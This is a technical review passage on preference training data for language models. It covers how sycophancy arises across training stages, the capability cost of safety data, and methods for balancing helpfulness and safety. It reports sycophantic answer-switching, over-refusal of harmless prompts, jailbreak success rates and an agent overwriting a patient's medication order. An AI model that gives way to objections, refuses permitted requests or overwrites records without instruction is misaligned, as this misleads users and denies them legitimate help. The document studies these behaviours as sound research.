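In Blank and colleagues' retrained versions of Tulu 3, training on the delta learning pairs raised the sycophancy rate from 11.4% to 27.0% when the user named no alternative answer, but lowered it from 71.4% to 59.7% when the user named one. The official DPO data lowered the latter rate by about as much, to 61.2%. These results suggest that naming an answer does affect their findings, although they say it doesn't because the findings depend on differences between models and not on absolute rates. The sycophancy transfer they describe may therefore apply mainly to objections that leave the model to find another answer by itself.

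### Deferring to a claim and giving way to an objection

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why the type of objection matters so much. The study covers 13 versions of models from five families, including Tulu 3 and Olmo 2 but not Olmo 3, and distinguishes deferring to a claim included with the question from abandoning an answer after the user objects.

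They also measured how firmly a model held its answer. Let $a$ be the answer the model prefers without any suggestion and $x$ the answer the user suggests. The model's initial lead, and the push that a suggestion gives it, are

$$\text{lead} = \log\frac{p(a)}{p(x)}, \qquad \text{push} = \text{lead before the suggestion} - \text{lead after it}$$

The model can switch to $x$ only if the push is at least as large as the initial lead. A model that rarely switches may be hard to influence, or it may have started with a large lead. SFT and later training made the leads roughly 2 to 20 times as large, so a lower switching rate doesn't always mean the model gives less weight to what the user says. Neither Blank and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues controlled for the initial lead.

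Every pretrained model already deferred to claims in the prompt. These models gave more weight to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger described as usually wrong, and later training mostly kept this order. This deference fits Yang and colleagues' finding that pretrained models often switched to a wrong answer, since all the rebuttals in that study contain a claim and half of them come before the question.

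By contrast, the tendency to give way to a bare objection came mostly from training after pretraining. When the user said "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models mostly kept their answers. Every further-trained model that could be compared with its pretrained version gave way more often, even on questions where the two were equally certain. The behavior was already present after SFT, which supports Yang and colleagues. DPO then lowered the rate for Tulu 3, in agreement with both other studies, but the rate for Olmo 2 rose through SFT, DPO and the final stage.

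When the user's reply proposed a specific answer, the models with further training switched to it 61% to 100% of the time. Every version of Olmo 2 after SFT switched even on all of the questions it had been completely certain about. Olmo 3 appears to behave the same way, with a switching rate of 97.5% after SFT.

Yao and colleagues determined the models' answers from the probabilities of single letters, and all three studies mainly used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Much larger models, or models that reason before they answer, might behave differently.

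### Where the studies disagree

DPO more than doubled Olmo 3's sycophancy when the user's objection named no alternative answer, but changed it little when the objection named a wrong answer. In the first case, the DPO stage accounts for about 60% of the sycophancy rate measured after it. In the second, nearly all of the sycophancy was already present after SFT.

The general claims do conflict. Yang and colleagues call the role of preference training "comparatively minor and inconsistent", which fairly describes their nine comparisons but not Olmo 3 under a bare objection. Blank and colleagues suggest that sycophancy is a feature of preference learning itself. That is too strong, because Tulu 3 became less sycophantic in its DPO stage, and its result changed when the researchers replaced the responses. We would expect this inconsistency between models if the makeup of the data determines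 the effect.

They also disagree about what developers should change. Yang and colleagues recommend starting with the pretraining and SFT data, while Blank and colleagues recommend taking chosen and rejected responses from models with similar levels of sycophancy, for example by having a judge pick from a large pool. Only the second recommendation has support from experiments that changed the data and retrained the model. Yang and colleagues compared finished checkpoints, so their results show when sycophancy appears but not which SFT examples cause it.

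Neither study gives much reason to blame human annotators for Olmo 3's behavior. The delta learning rule, which needs no annotators, had a greater effect on how the model handled objections than GPT-4.1's judgments did.

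## Effects on capability

A benchmark score can fall after preference training because the model has lost a skill, or because it still has the skill but no longer gives answers the test can score. Both may have happened to Olmo 3 when Blank and colleagues reversed the labels on its delta learning pairs. Safety data can also cause both problems, though it caused neither in several experiments.

### Larger models and small shares of safety data

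In 2022, Bai and colleagues tested Anthropic's models before and after RLHF on seven language benchmarks, including MMLU and TriviaQA. The small models' average accuracy fell. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained no worked examples and stayed about the same when it included some. TriviaQA was the only benchmark on which these large models did not improve.

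Size may be only part of the reason. Anthropic had collected its preference data mainly with 52-billion-parameter models, so the responses resembled what the largest model would have written. The multiple-choice prompts also listed the possible answers, which tended to help large models and hurt small ones.

The results for programming followed the same pattern, although the preference data contained hardly any code. RLHF on models already tuned on Python lowered the HumanEval scores of small models and raised those of large ones. The gains were modest, and putting a few code examples in the original model's prompt worked slightly better. RLHF probably made the large models better at following instructions without teaching them much about programming.

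Bai and colleagues mixed summarization comparisons with chat comparisons, and large reward models trained on the mixture were as accurate on each kind as models trained on that kind alone. A request to summarize an article is easy to tell apart from other chat, so the two kinds of data should rarely conflict. But the experiment tested only reward models, which score summaries, and not models that write them.

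OpenAI's three large test models from 2024 had similar capability scores, although they differed widely in how often they refused safe prompts. Mu and colleagues report MMLU scores of 75.9% for the helpfulness-only model, 75.6% for the one with human safety data, and 74.4% for the one with rule-based rewards. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the scores were 38.5%, 39.8% and 38.8%. With standard errors of just under 1 point on MMLU and 2 points on GPQA, these differences could easily be noise. Human safety data was a very small part of the mixture, even in SFT, where it made up about 3%, so these results provide little evidence about the effect of larger shares.

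### Training mostly or only on safety data

Mou, Zhou and colleagues tested much larger shares of safety data in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025). They trained instruction-tuned models on 4,000 safety examples, either alone or with 12,000 general ones, and compared SFT with DPO. For DPO, the general examples were helpfulness pairs from Anthropic's dataset. The last column shows how often jailbreaks from a public test set succeeded.

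| Model | Training | Safety share | MMLU | MATH-500 | Successful jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | – | 54.5% | 45.8% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | 100% | 9.3% | 32.6% | 0.05% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | 25% | 63.4% | 42.0% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO | 100% | 11.8% | 45.8% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO | 25% | 55.0% | 47.4% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | – | 70.4% | 71.2% | 40% |
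| Qwen2.5 7B | SFT | 100% | 67.2% | 60.4% | 0.05% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | SFT | 25% | 68.8% | 61.4% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | DPO | 100% | 70.0% | 66.4% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | DPO | 25% | 70.5% | 69.2% | 30% |

After DPO on safety pairs alone, Llama scored 11.8% on MMLU, but its score on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, did not change. Lost knowledge alone can't explain the MMLU score, because guessing among the four options would give 25%. Mou and colleagues read responses from such models and found that they often refused harmless instructions. These refusals probably explain most of the drop.

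Qwen's loss in math after SFT looks more like lost skill. Its MATH-500 score fell by about 11 points, and adding general data recovered only one point. The general data may have contributed to the loss, since some of its answers may be worse than the model's own.

Adding general data also made the models easier to attack. In a separate SFT test with 4,000 safety examples and 4,000 to 20,000 general ones, more general data preserved more capability but reduced the safety gains. The total number of examples also grew, so this test doesn't separate the effect of the data's proportions from the effect of its size.

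However, training on safety data alone does not always harm capability. Mou and colleagues repeated the SFT runs with LoRA, which freezes the model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones. With only safety data, Llama scored 53.5% on MMLU and 45.6% on MATH-500, close to its original scores, and fewer than 1% of the jailbreaks succeeded. Mistral 7B, a third model, still lost about 3 points on MMLU with LoRA, compared with more than 50 when all its weights were trained.

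### The safety tax on reasoning models

Safety training can disrupt the long chain of thought that reasoning models write before they answer. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave this loss its name in *Safety Tax*. They used SFT to train s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on Qwen 32B, on 1,000 harmful questions with responses in one of two styles. Their own DirectRefusal dataset has a short, fixed line of reasoning followed by a flat refusal, while SafeChain, an earlier dataset, has longer reasoning.

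DirectRefusal cut the share of harmful answers from 60.4% to 0.8%, but average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks fell from 63.4% to 32.5%. The latter score was below the 40.8% Qwen scored before any reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy only to 56.3%, but left 30.8% of answers harmful.

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-1*, report a much better result, also from SFT on 1,000 examples. They collected about 41,000 harmful requests and had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answer each one after working through a written safety policy. GPT-4o graded the responses, and the team selected a varied set of 1,000 from the examples with perfect scores.

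They trained five models that DeepSeek had made by teaching smaller models to imitate R1. The average share of safe responses rose from 54% to 94%, while average reasoning accuracy fell from 61.2% to 60.1%. The paper's summary reports these changes as "40%" and "1.1%", both of which are percentage points. The 7-billion-parameter model lost 3.0 points of reasoning accuracy, while the 32-billion-parameter model gained 1.3. One of the five benchmarks has only 30 questions, so one question on it changes a model's average by about 0.7 points.

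Two other teams trained models on the same STAR-1 data and found larger losses. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) used three of the same R1-distilled models in *SAVeR²*. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1 in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. Each team averaged over a different set of benchmarks. All the results in the table come from SFT.

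| Study | Model | Safety data | Reasoning before | Reasoning after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | R1-distilled 1.5B | STAR-1 | 44.2% | 43.0% | −1.2 |
| Wang and colleagues | R1-distilled 7B | STAR-1 | 60.4% | 57.4% | −3.0 |
| Wang and colleagues | R1-distilled 14B | STAR-1 | 70.2% | 68.8% | −1.4 |
| Sun and colleagues | R1-distilled 1.5B | STAR-1 | 45.9% | 43.5% | −2.5 |
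| Sun and colleagues | R1-distilled 7B | STAR-1 | 65.5% | 61.5% | −4.0 |
| Sun and colleagues | R1-distilled 14B | STAR-1 | 73.4% | 68.7% | −4.7 |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | STAR-1 | 57.8% | 40.7% | −17.1 |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | DirectRefusal | 57.8% | 18.5% | −39.3 |

On the same three models, Sun and colleagues measured an average loss of 3.7 points, and Wang and colleagues measured 1.9. Both teams found that HumanEval programming scores fell by 5.5 to 8.5 points on the two larger models. STAR-1 therefore seems to lower these models' reasoning scores by a few points, somewhat more than its summary suggests.

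The 17-point loss in s1.1-7B needs another explanation. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the STAR-1 responses, so R1-distilled models had already learned to write in a similar style. Xie and colleagues also used a learning rate five times that of Wang and colleagues, which changes the model more with each update. The two experiments differed in model, learning rate and benchmarks, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

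Xie and colleagues suspected that the mismatch in style caused the loss in accuracy, so they had s1.1-7B rewrite the safety examples in its own words before training on them. This raised reasoning accuracy after training from 18.5% to 48.7% with DirectRefusal, but only from 40.7% to 44.1% with STAR-1, so style explains little of the loss with STAR-1. Rewriting DirectRefusal also replaced one repeated line of reasoning with many different ones, which may account for some of the improvement.

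### How much safety data a reasoning model needs

When Xie and colleagues increased the DirectRefusal training set from 100 to 600 examples, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. In another test, they kept the total at 600 and raised the share of rewritten examples from 0% to 100%, and accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. The 16.4% and 29.0% figures should both describe training on 600 original examples, so results apparently vary a lot between runs.

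Models may need very few examples to learn to refuse. After training on only 10 STAR-1 examples, s1.1-7B had an average safety score of 98.2%, compared with 98.4% after training on the full 1,000. But over-refusal was worse with the smaller set. The model answered 30% of safe XSTest prompts, compared with 49% after training on all 1,000 examples.

Adding more data of the same kind can also bring little benefit. When Wang and colleagues trained the R1-distilled 7B model on 40,000 SafeChain examples instead of 1,000, its safety score rose from 67.1% to 70.6% and its reasoning score fell from 60.6% to 59.7%. Training on 1,000 STAR-1 examples gave a safety score of 93.3% but lowered the reasoning score by about 2 more points.

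Mixing safety data with other data can reduce the capability lost to safety training. In *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025), including 50 STAR-1 examples in reasoning training greatly reduced successful attacks without reducing reasoning performance. Wang and colleagues supplemented STAR-1 with up to 915 harmless requests and helpful answers, with each request resembling a harmful one in the dataset. Averaged over two models, the share of safe prompts answered rose from 68.9% to 78.1% and reasoning accuracy from 56.3% to 57.2%, while the safety score fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

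During SFT for the open model *ZGCM-1* (2026), large shares of long-reasoning examples made the model worse at following instructions, so its developers adjusted the data balance.

Sun and colleagues combined safety, reasoning and ordinary harmless prompts in reinforcement learning, after a short SFT stage. Their method also prevents the safety data from directly opposing the reasoning data. If $g_s$ and $g_r$ are the safety and reasoning gradients, it replaces the safety gradient with

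$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\;g_s\cdot g_r)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r$$

When the dot product is negative, the two gradients conflict, and the formula removes the part of $g_s$ that works against reasoning. Otherwise it leaves $g_s$ unchanged. This prevents a loss of reasoning performance only to a first approximation, for small enough steps.

Average capability changed by +1.5, −0.7 and +0.5 points in the three R1-distilled models, but the 7-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. Without reasoning data, it fell further, to 30.1%, and the MATH-500 score was 90.6% instead of 93.1%. With reasoning data but without the gradient correction, the scores were 32.5% on LiveCodeBench and 90.6% on MATH-500, so the mixture alone did not preserve the model's math performance.

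Other training methods may avoid most of the loss of capability without changing the mixture. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) found that SFT with LoRA avoided this loss, known as the safety tax. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), Latif, Dailey and colleagues made a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model safer without SFT or preference pairs. They tried random changes to its weights and moved the weights toward the changes that scored better on 30 prompts. The model kept most of its accuracy on 200 math problems.

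### Varying the share of privacy pairs

Yang, Liu and Li (2026), in *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, varied the share of privacy pairs in DPO while holding the number of training steps fixed. Every run drew from 500 helpfulness and 500 harmlessness pairs from Anthropic's data, plus a varying number of privacy pairs, in which the rejected response reveals an invented private identifier and the chosen one doesn't.

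The table gives the accuracy of two Gemma models, with 270 million and 2 billion parameters, on held-out pairs. A model gets a pair right when it assigns the chosen response a higher average log-probability per token than the rejected one.

| Privacy pairs | Share | 270M: helpfulness | 270M: harmlessness | 2B: helpfulness | 2B: harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 57.9% | 46.1% | 61.1% | 44.4% |
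| 269 | 21% | 58.0% | 44.1% | 61.6% | 43.1% |
| 538 | 35% | 58.0% | 43.6% | 60.9% | 43.1% |
| 1,076 | 52% | 58.8% | 42.7% | 59.8% | 48.9% |

In the smaller model, harmlessness accuracy fell steadily as the share of privacy data rose. The larger model showed no such trend. Its best harmlessness accuracy came at the highest share, but that result varied by about 7 points between runs. All the harmlessness scores were below 50%, so both models usually favored the more harmful response with every mixture.

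No privacy share was best on every measure. The highest share did best on the main privacy measure, which was how low a probability a model assigned to the invented identifiers, but it had the worst harmlessness score in the smaller model and the worst helpfulness score in the larger one. The privacy measure also favors models trained on the privacy pairs, because it tested the same identifiers that those pairs had trained them to avoid. The model trained without the pairs had never seen the identifiers, so it could not have memorized them.

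These differences are small for a test with 150 pairs of each kind. The fall in the smaller model's harmlessness accuracy is about five pairs. Each run also lasted only 100 steps and apparently used about 100 pairs, so a higher privacy share left very few harmlessness pairs for training.

### UltraMix and the effect of filtering

Developers can also choose preference data to improve capability. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained models with DPO on five public datasets separately and tested them on 14 benchmarks. TuluDPO, which has about 270,000 pairs on many subjects, produced the best overall results.

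Training on Code-Preference-Pairs, the most specialized dataset, improved coding in two models of similar size but weakened performance on science questions in only one of them. Llama 3.1 8B's HumanEval score rose from 57.9% to 70.7%, but its score on the science questions in ARC-Challenge fell from 55.0% to 45.1%. Qwen2.5 7B gained about 12 points on HumanEval with no loss on ARC-Challenge.

The researchers then used a language model to judge the subject, difficulty and quality of every prompt in the five datasets, and a reward model to score both responses in each pair. In the four general datasets, the reward model agreed with the original preference label on only about 70% to 80% of pairs.

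They built their own mixture, UltraMix, in three steps. The last column of the table is the mean of the published averages for eight models.

| Dataset | Selection step | Pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | – | About 270,000 | 47.4 |
| First UltraMix | Filter all five datasets | 170,000 | 47.6 |
| Second UltraMix | Add 17,000 math and coding pairs | 187,000 | 48.6 |
| Final UltraMix | Add 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs | 190,000 | 49.0 |

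The researchers first kept only pairs that had good or excellent prompts harder than "very easy" and whose chosen response was preferred by the reward model. They then dropped pairs whose chosen response scored in the bottom quarter of its dataset. For Code-Preference-Pairs, they set the cutoff at the 80th percentile to keep code from taking up too much of the mixture. Finally, they removed duplicates.

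Filtering made the dataset 37% smaller than TuluDPO without lowering the average score, although two of the eight models did slightly worse. Llama also got worse at instruction following, programming and harder math. The researchers thought the filter had removed too many useful examples of some tasks, so they added pairs to compensate. All eight models improved with each addition. The final mixture is 30% smaller than TuluDPO. It brought Llama's HumanEval score to 69.1%, almost as high as Code-Preference-Pairs did, while raising its ARC-Challenge score to 58.7%.

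About 1.4 of the 1.6 points gained over TuluDPO came from the two additions. The balance of tasks may therefore have mattered more than filtering, although the additions also made the dataset larger and the last one relaxed the standard for prompt quality. In ablations, the researchers found that filtering by quality, reward and task together worked better than filtering by any one alone. This shows that the filters complement each other, but it doesn't measure the effect of the proportions.

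The published task shares don't settle the question either, because they are inconsistent with the pair counts. Math and coding make up 42% of the first UltraMix and 37% of the second, although the step between them added 17,000 math and coding pairs, which should have raised the share to about 47%. Measuring the effect of proportion would require keeping the total at 190,000 pairs, applying the same quality filters, and changing only how many pairs come from each task.

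## Ways to choose the proportions

Djuhera and colleagues arrived at UltraMix's proportions by testing a first mixture and adding pairs for the tasks on which it had weakened performance. More systematic methods differ in what the developer controls and in how much work it takes to change the balance later.

| Approach | What the developer sets | How to change the balance later |
|---|---|---|
| Grid of fixed mixes | The share of each subset | Train again with new shares |
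| Adaptive mixing | Which subsets count as separate goals | Train again with the goals redefined |
| Separate labels for each goal | A rule or limit for when safety overrides helpfulness | Train again with a new rule |
| Preference vectors | The weight of each goal, after training | Add up the model's weights differently, which takes seconds |
| Training in sequence | The order of the goals | Repeat one or more stages |

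### Grids of fixed mixes

In a grid search, the developer trains one model on each of many mixtures, tests them all, and keeps the best. Anthropic's eleven reward model mixtures were a grid with two subsets. If the shares of $k$ subsets vary in steps of 10 percentage points, the number of possible mixtures is

$$\binom{k+9}{10}$$

which is 11 for two subsets, 66 for three, 286 for four and 1,001 for five. Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, report that a DPO run on an 8-billion-parameter model took about an hour on eight H100 chips. At that speed, 66 mixtures would take almost three days and 1,001 would take six weeks, with only one run of each. A developer can use wider steps or smaller models, but small pilot runs can point to the wrong mixture if they repeat the data less often than the full run does.

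With a grid search, the developer can choose the best proportions by any test, including tests for over-refusal and sycophancy, whereas the faster methods mostly rely on training losses or on labels in the data.

### Adaptive mixing with AutoMixAlign

*AutoMixAlign* (Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues, 2025) varies the proportions during a single DPO run. It first trains a specialist model on each subset alone and records its loss on every pair. These losses then serve as targets for a generalist model trained on all the subsets.

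For a pair $z$ from subset $i$, let $\ell(\theta,z)$ be the generalist's DPO loss and $\ell(\theta_i,z)$ the specialist's. The generalist's average shortfall on the subset is

$$E_i(\theta) = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{z\in D_i}\max\big(0,\;\ell(\theta,z)-\ell(\theta_i,z)\big)$$

where $D_i$ is the subset and $n_i$ its number of pairs. Once the generalist matches the specialist on a pair, the pair counts as zero and stops affecting training. The overall objective is

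$$\min_\theta\,\max_i\,E_i(\theta)$$

which means making the largest shortfall as small as possible. Comparing raw losses would work less well, because a subset with noisy labels can have a high loss that no amount of training will lower, and it would keep attracting weight.

Training alternates between updating the subsets' weights and updating the model. Each subset has an internal weight $q_i$, and all of these start out equal. If $e_i$ is the average shortfall on the current batch, the update is

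$$q_i \leftarrow \frac{q_i\exp(e_i)}{\sum_j q_j\exp(e_j)}, \qquad \alpha_i = 0.9\,q_i + \frac{0.1}{k}$$

The second formula keeps every subset's final weight, $\alpha_i$, above zero. With two subsets, neither can fall below 5%.

The reweighting version draws equally from every subset and multiplies each subset's loss by $\alpha_i$. The resampling version draws pairs in proportion to $\alpha_i$ and gives every pair equal weight. It also uses $e_i/q_i$ in place of $e_i$ in the exponent, to compensate for drawing less often from low-weight subsets.

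Here is one update with two subsets and invented losses.

| Subset | Generalist's loss | Specialist's loss | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Helpfulness | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Safety | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Safety | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The average shortfall is 0.25 for helpfulness and 0.10 for safety. Starting from equal weights, reweighting raises $q$ for helpfulness to $e^{0.25}/(e^{0.25}+e^{0.10}) \approx 0.537$, which makes its final weight 53.4%. Resampling doubles both exponents because each $q_i$ is 0.5, so the final weight for helpfulness is 56.7%. If the shortfalls stayed the same for ten updates, reweighting would give helpfulness about 79%. In practice, the extra weight reduces the shortfall, and the weights move back toward each other. Corrado and colleagues saw this when they combined helpfulness and coding data.

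They tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter model with three combinations of public datasets. The table shows average benchmark scores.

| Method | Helpfulness and coding | Helpfulness and harmlessness | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 36.1 | 31.9 | 39.2 |
| All pairs pooled | 35.1 | 49.4 | 51.0 |
| Equal sampling from each subset | 35.5 | 53.2 | 45.0 |
| Average of the specialists' weights | 39.4 | 50.5 | 51.5 |
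| AutoMixAlign, reweighting | 41.8 | 53.5 | 54.4 |
| AutoMixAlign, resampling | 40.2 | 53.8 | 53.2 |

Neither equal sampling nor pooling was reliable. Equal sampling beat pooling by about 4 points for helpfulness and harmlessness, but lost to it by 6 points for all three goals. Both rules left the model worse than it started on helpfulness and coding. Corrado and colleagues report an improvement of "up to 9.42%", which is the 9.4-point gap between reweighting and equal sampling in the last column. Reweighting beat pooling there by 3.4 points. They evaluated one model per method, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

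Adapting the proportions accounted for less than half of the 9.4 points. When the team kept the weights equal throughout but still ignored pairs on which the generalist had matched the specialist, the average for all three goals was 52.6 with reweighting and 52.1 with resampling. Adaptive weights added only 1.8 and 1.1 points. Stopping training on a subset at the right time seems to have mattered more than choosing how much of it to use, probably because equal sampling overfit the coding data. Equal sampling cut the score on one coding benchmark from 49.9% to 27.7%.

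Reweighting can waste data when there are many subsets. In a test with one set of 10,000 safety pairs and ten copies of a 250-pair coding set, reweighting drew only about 1,100 safety pairs per pass. At most 90% of the model's responses were non-toxic with reweighting, compared with almost 100% with resampling.

The whole procedure takes about as much compute as two ordinary DPO runs, however many subsets there are. But the developer can't choose what to optimize, because the method prioritizes the largest shortfall in loss, whether or not users would notice it. The benchmarks also didn't measure over-refusal.

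### Two labels on the same pair

When a mixture contains both helpfulness and safety comparisons, the number of each determines how the model resolves conflicts between the two, partly because each pair usually has only one label. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) labeled each pair of responses separately for which was more helpful and which was less harmful, and also marked each response as safe or unsafe. Anthropic's data instead uses different prompts for the two kinds of judgment.

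As Meta did for Llama 2, Ji and colleagues trained separate models for the two goals. The helpfulness reward model $R$ uses the ordinary loss. The other, called a cost model, $C$, also learns from the safety marks through the added loss

$$-\log\sigma\big(s\,C(x,y)\big)$$

where $s$ is $+1$ for a harmful response and $-1$ for a harmless one. This gives zero a meaning that it lacks in an ordinary reward model, because harmful responses should score above it and harmless ones below. Reinforcement learning can then use a limit $d$ on the average cost in place of a fixed ratio. Leaving out the usual divergence penalty, the objective is

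$$\max_\theta\,\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]-\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big]-d\big)$$

The developer chooses only a limit on how harmful responses can be on average. Training sets the balance by raising the weight $\lambda$ when average harmfulness exceeds the limit and lowering $\lambda$ when it is within the limit.

Ji and colleagues compared this with ordinary RLHF on single labels, for which annotators had weighed helpfulness and harmlessness together. Across three starting models, win rates against the starting model were higher with separate labels, by 3 to 6 points on helpfulness and 0.4 to 6 points on harmlessness. The training algorithm also differed, so the separate labels may not account for the whole improvement.

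### Safety as a constraint

A limit on the average cost still allows some harmful responses, as long as enough others are very safe. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, aim for a model that never gives an unsafe response. They start from helpfulness labels and edit the pairs. If the more helpful response is safe, the pair stays as it is. If it is unsafe and the other response is safe, they swap the labels. If both responses are unsafe, they drop the pair. The loss is

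$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_c)-s_\theta(x,y_r)-(h_r-h_c)\,\Delta\big)\Big]$$

where $s_\theta$ is DPO's implicit score and $h$ is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. The margin $\Delta$ applies only when a safe response faces an unsafe one, and it demands a wider gap between them. In theory it doesn't change the best possible model, which already puts an infinite gap between safe and unsafe responses, but it can speed up training toward that model.

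A public cost model classified about 97% of the trained model's responses to PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts as harmless. The table shows results on XSTest's 250 safe and 200 harmful prompts.

| Training | Safe prompts refused | Harmless responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness labels | 0% | 14.5% |
| The same, without pairs whose chosen response is unsafe | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| DPO on harmlessness labels | 4.0% | 81.5% |
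| Reinforcement learning with a limit on average cost | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

Removing the pairs with unsafe winners helped only a little, so the swapped pairs were evidently important. They are direct examples of a helpful answer losing because it is unsafe.

However, SafeDPO's over-refusal rate was three to four times that of the other safety-trained models in the table. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the strict constraint. The dataset may also have contributed, because Ji and colleagues built it around 19 categories of harm and it probably has few borderline prompts that deserve a full answer. Human raters also gave SafeDPO a helpfulness score of 0.50, compared with 0.87 for the model before preference training, although automatic judges rated SafeDPO as more helpful.

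Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, set a target for the size of each preference as well as its direction. Let $y_1$ be the more helpful response and $y_2$ the less helpful one, and let $S$ be 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one. The loss is

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\frac{g}{\tau}\right)^2, \qquad g=\tfrac{3}{2}S(y_1)-\tfrac{1}{2}S(y_2)-\tfrac{1}{2}$$

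The number $\tau$ plays the same role as $\beta$ in DPO. A positive target $g$ favors the more helpful response, and a negative target favors the less helpful one.

| More helpful response | Less helpful response | SafeDPO | Bi-factorial target $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | Keep, with margin | +1 |
| Safe | Safe | Keep | +0.5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Drop | −0.5 |
| Unsafe | Safe | Swap, with margin | −1 |

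The methods differ most when both responses in a pair are unsafe. Under SafeDPO, such pairs contribute nothing to training, while bi-factorial optimization trains the model to prefer the less helpful response, on the view that harmful advice is worse when it is detailed.

Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 30,000 helpfulness and 30,000 safety pairs. On prompts meant to elicit harmful text, 95% of its responses were harmless, compared with 40% after ordinary DPO on the same mixture. It scored slightly lower on AlpacaEval, a test of helpfulness (13.3 versus 14.7). Much of the safety gain may have come from the squared loss, because IPO, an older method with a squared loss and the same target for every pair, reached 90%.

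Results still varied with how the batches were drawn. In a version of the method without the final $\tfrac{1}{2}$ in $g$, drawing equal numbers from both datasets gave 93% harmless responses, while drawing at random from the combined data gave 89% and a higher helpfulness score. This is puzzling because two datasets of 30,000 pairs should contribute equally on average either way. The balance within each batch may matter, or the two runs may have differed by chance.

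### Combining preference vectors after training

All of these methods fix the balance before or during training. Liang and colleagues postpone the choice. They use DPO to train one model on the helpfulness labels and another on the same labels reversed, then subtract the second model's weights from the first's. They do the same for harmlessness and add the two differences, called preference vectors, to a base model:

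$$\theta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \eta_{\text{help}}\,(\theta_{\text{help}+}-\theta_{\text{help}-}) + \eta_{\text{harm}}\,(\theta_{\text{harm}+}-\theta_{\text{harm}-})$$

The signs $+$ and $-$ mark the models trained on the original and reversed labels. The coefficients $\eta$ set the strength of each preference, and changing them requires no further training. The next table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B with both coefficients at 1. The two scores come from public reward and cost models, and higher is better for both.

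| Method | Helpfulness score | Harmlessness score | Harmless questions refused | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with a limit on average cost | 1.58 | 5.44 | 21% | 19 hours |
| Average of two RLHF models' weights | 1.81 | 5.57 | 19% | 31 hours |
| Bi-factorial optimization | 0.74 | −1.59 | 6.5% | 1 hour |
| Preference vectors | 2.00 | 3.25 | 10% | 4 hours |

Preference vectors produced the most helpful model. It refused about half as often as the models trained with reinforcement learning, but it was less safe. Bi-factorial optimization did much worse on harmlessness in this comparison than in Zhang and colleagues' tests, which used different training data and a different measure.

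The vectors can interfere with each other. In a 3-billion-parameter model, adding vectors for honesty and psychological support lowered the helpfulness score from 1.39 to 1.01 and the harmlessness score from 3.59 to 2.67. The developer still has to find good coefficients, though each candidate requires only a round of testing. Small changes in the coefficients can matter. When Corrado and colleagues averaged a helpfulness specialist and a harmlessness specialist with equal weights, nearly 100% of responses were non-toxic, but only 78% were when the helpfulness specialist had a weight of 75% and the harmlessness specialist 25%.

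*Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Erdogan, 2026) treats the model as linear around its starting weights to make the vectors add up more predictably. With a 1-billion-parameter model and vectors for helpfulness and verbosity, this gave smoother control than ordinary vectors, especially with large coefficients. The experiment did not include safety.

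### Training in sequence

A developer can also train on one goal at a time. In earlier studies of chatbots, further training often eroded a model's safety, even when the new data was harmless. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) reports a different pattern in agents that use tools.

The agents attempted 144 simulated tasks, and a language model gave each attempt separate safety and helpfulness scores from 0 to 3. The safe action was rarely to refuse. For example, one task asked the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin without giving the new dose. A Qwen model guessed a dose and overwrote an existing order before safety training, but asked the user for the new dose afterwards.

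Plaut used DPO to train four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters for safety, for helpfulness, for each in turn, and for both at once. To measure how much of the safety training survived, he compared the sequence with training on a single goal:

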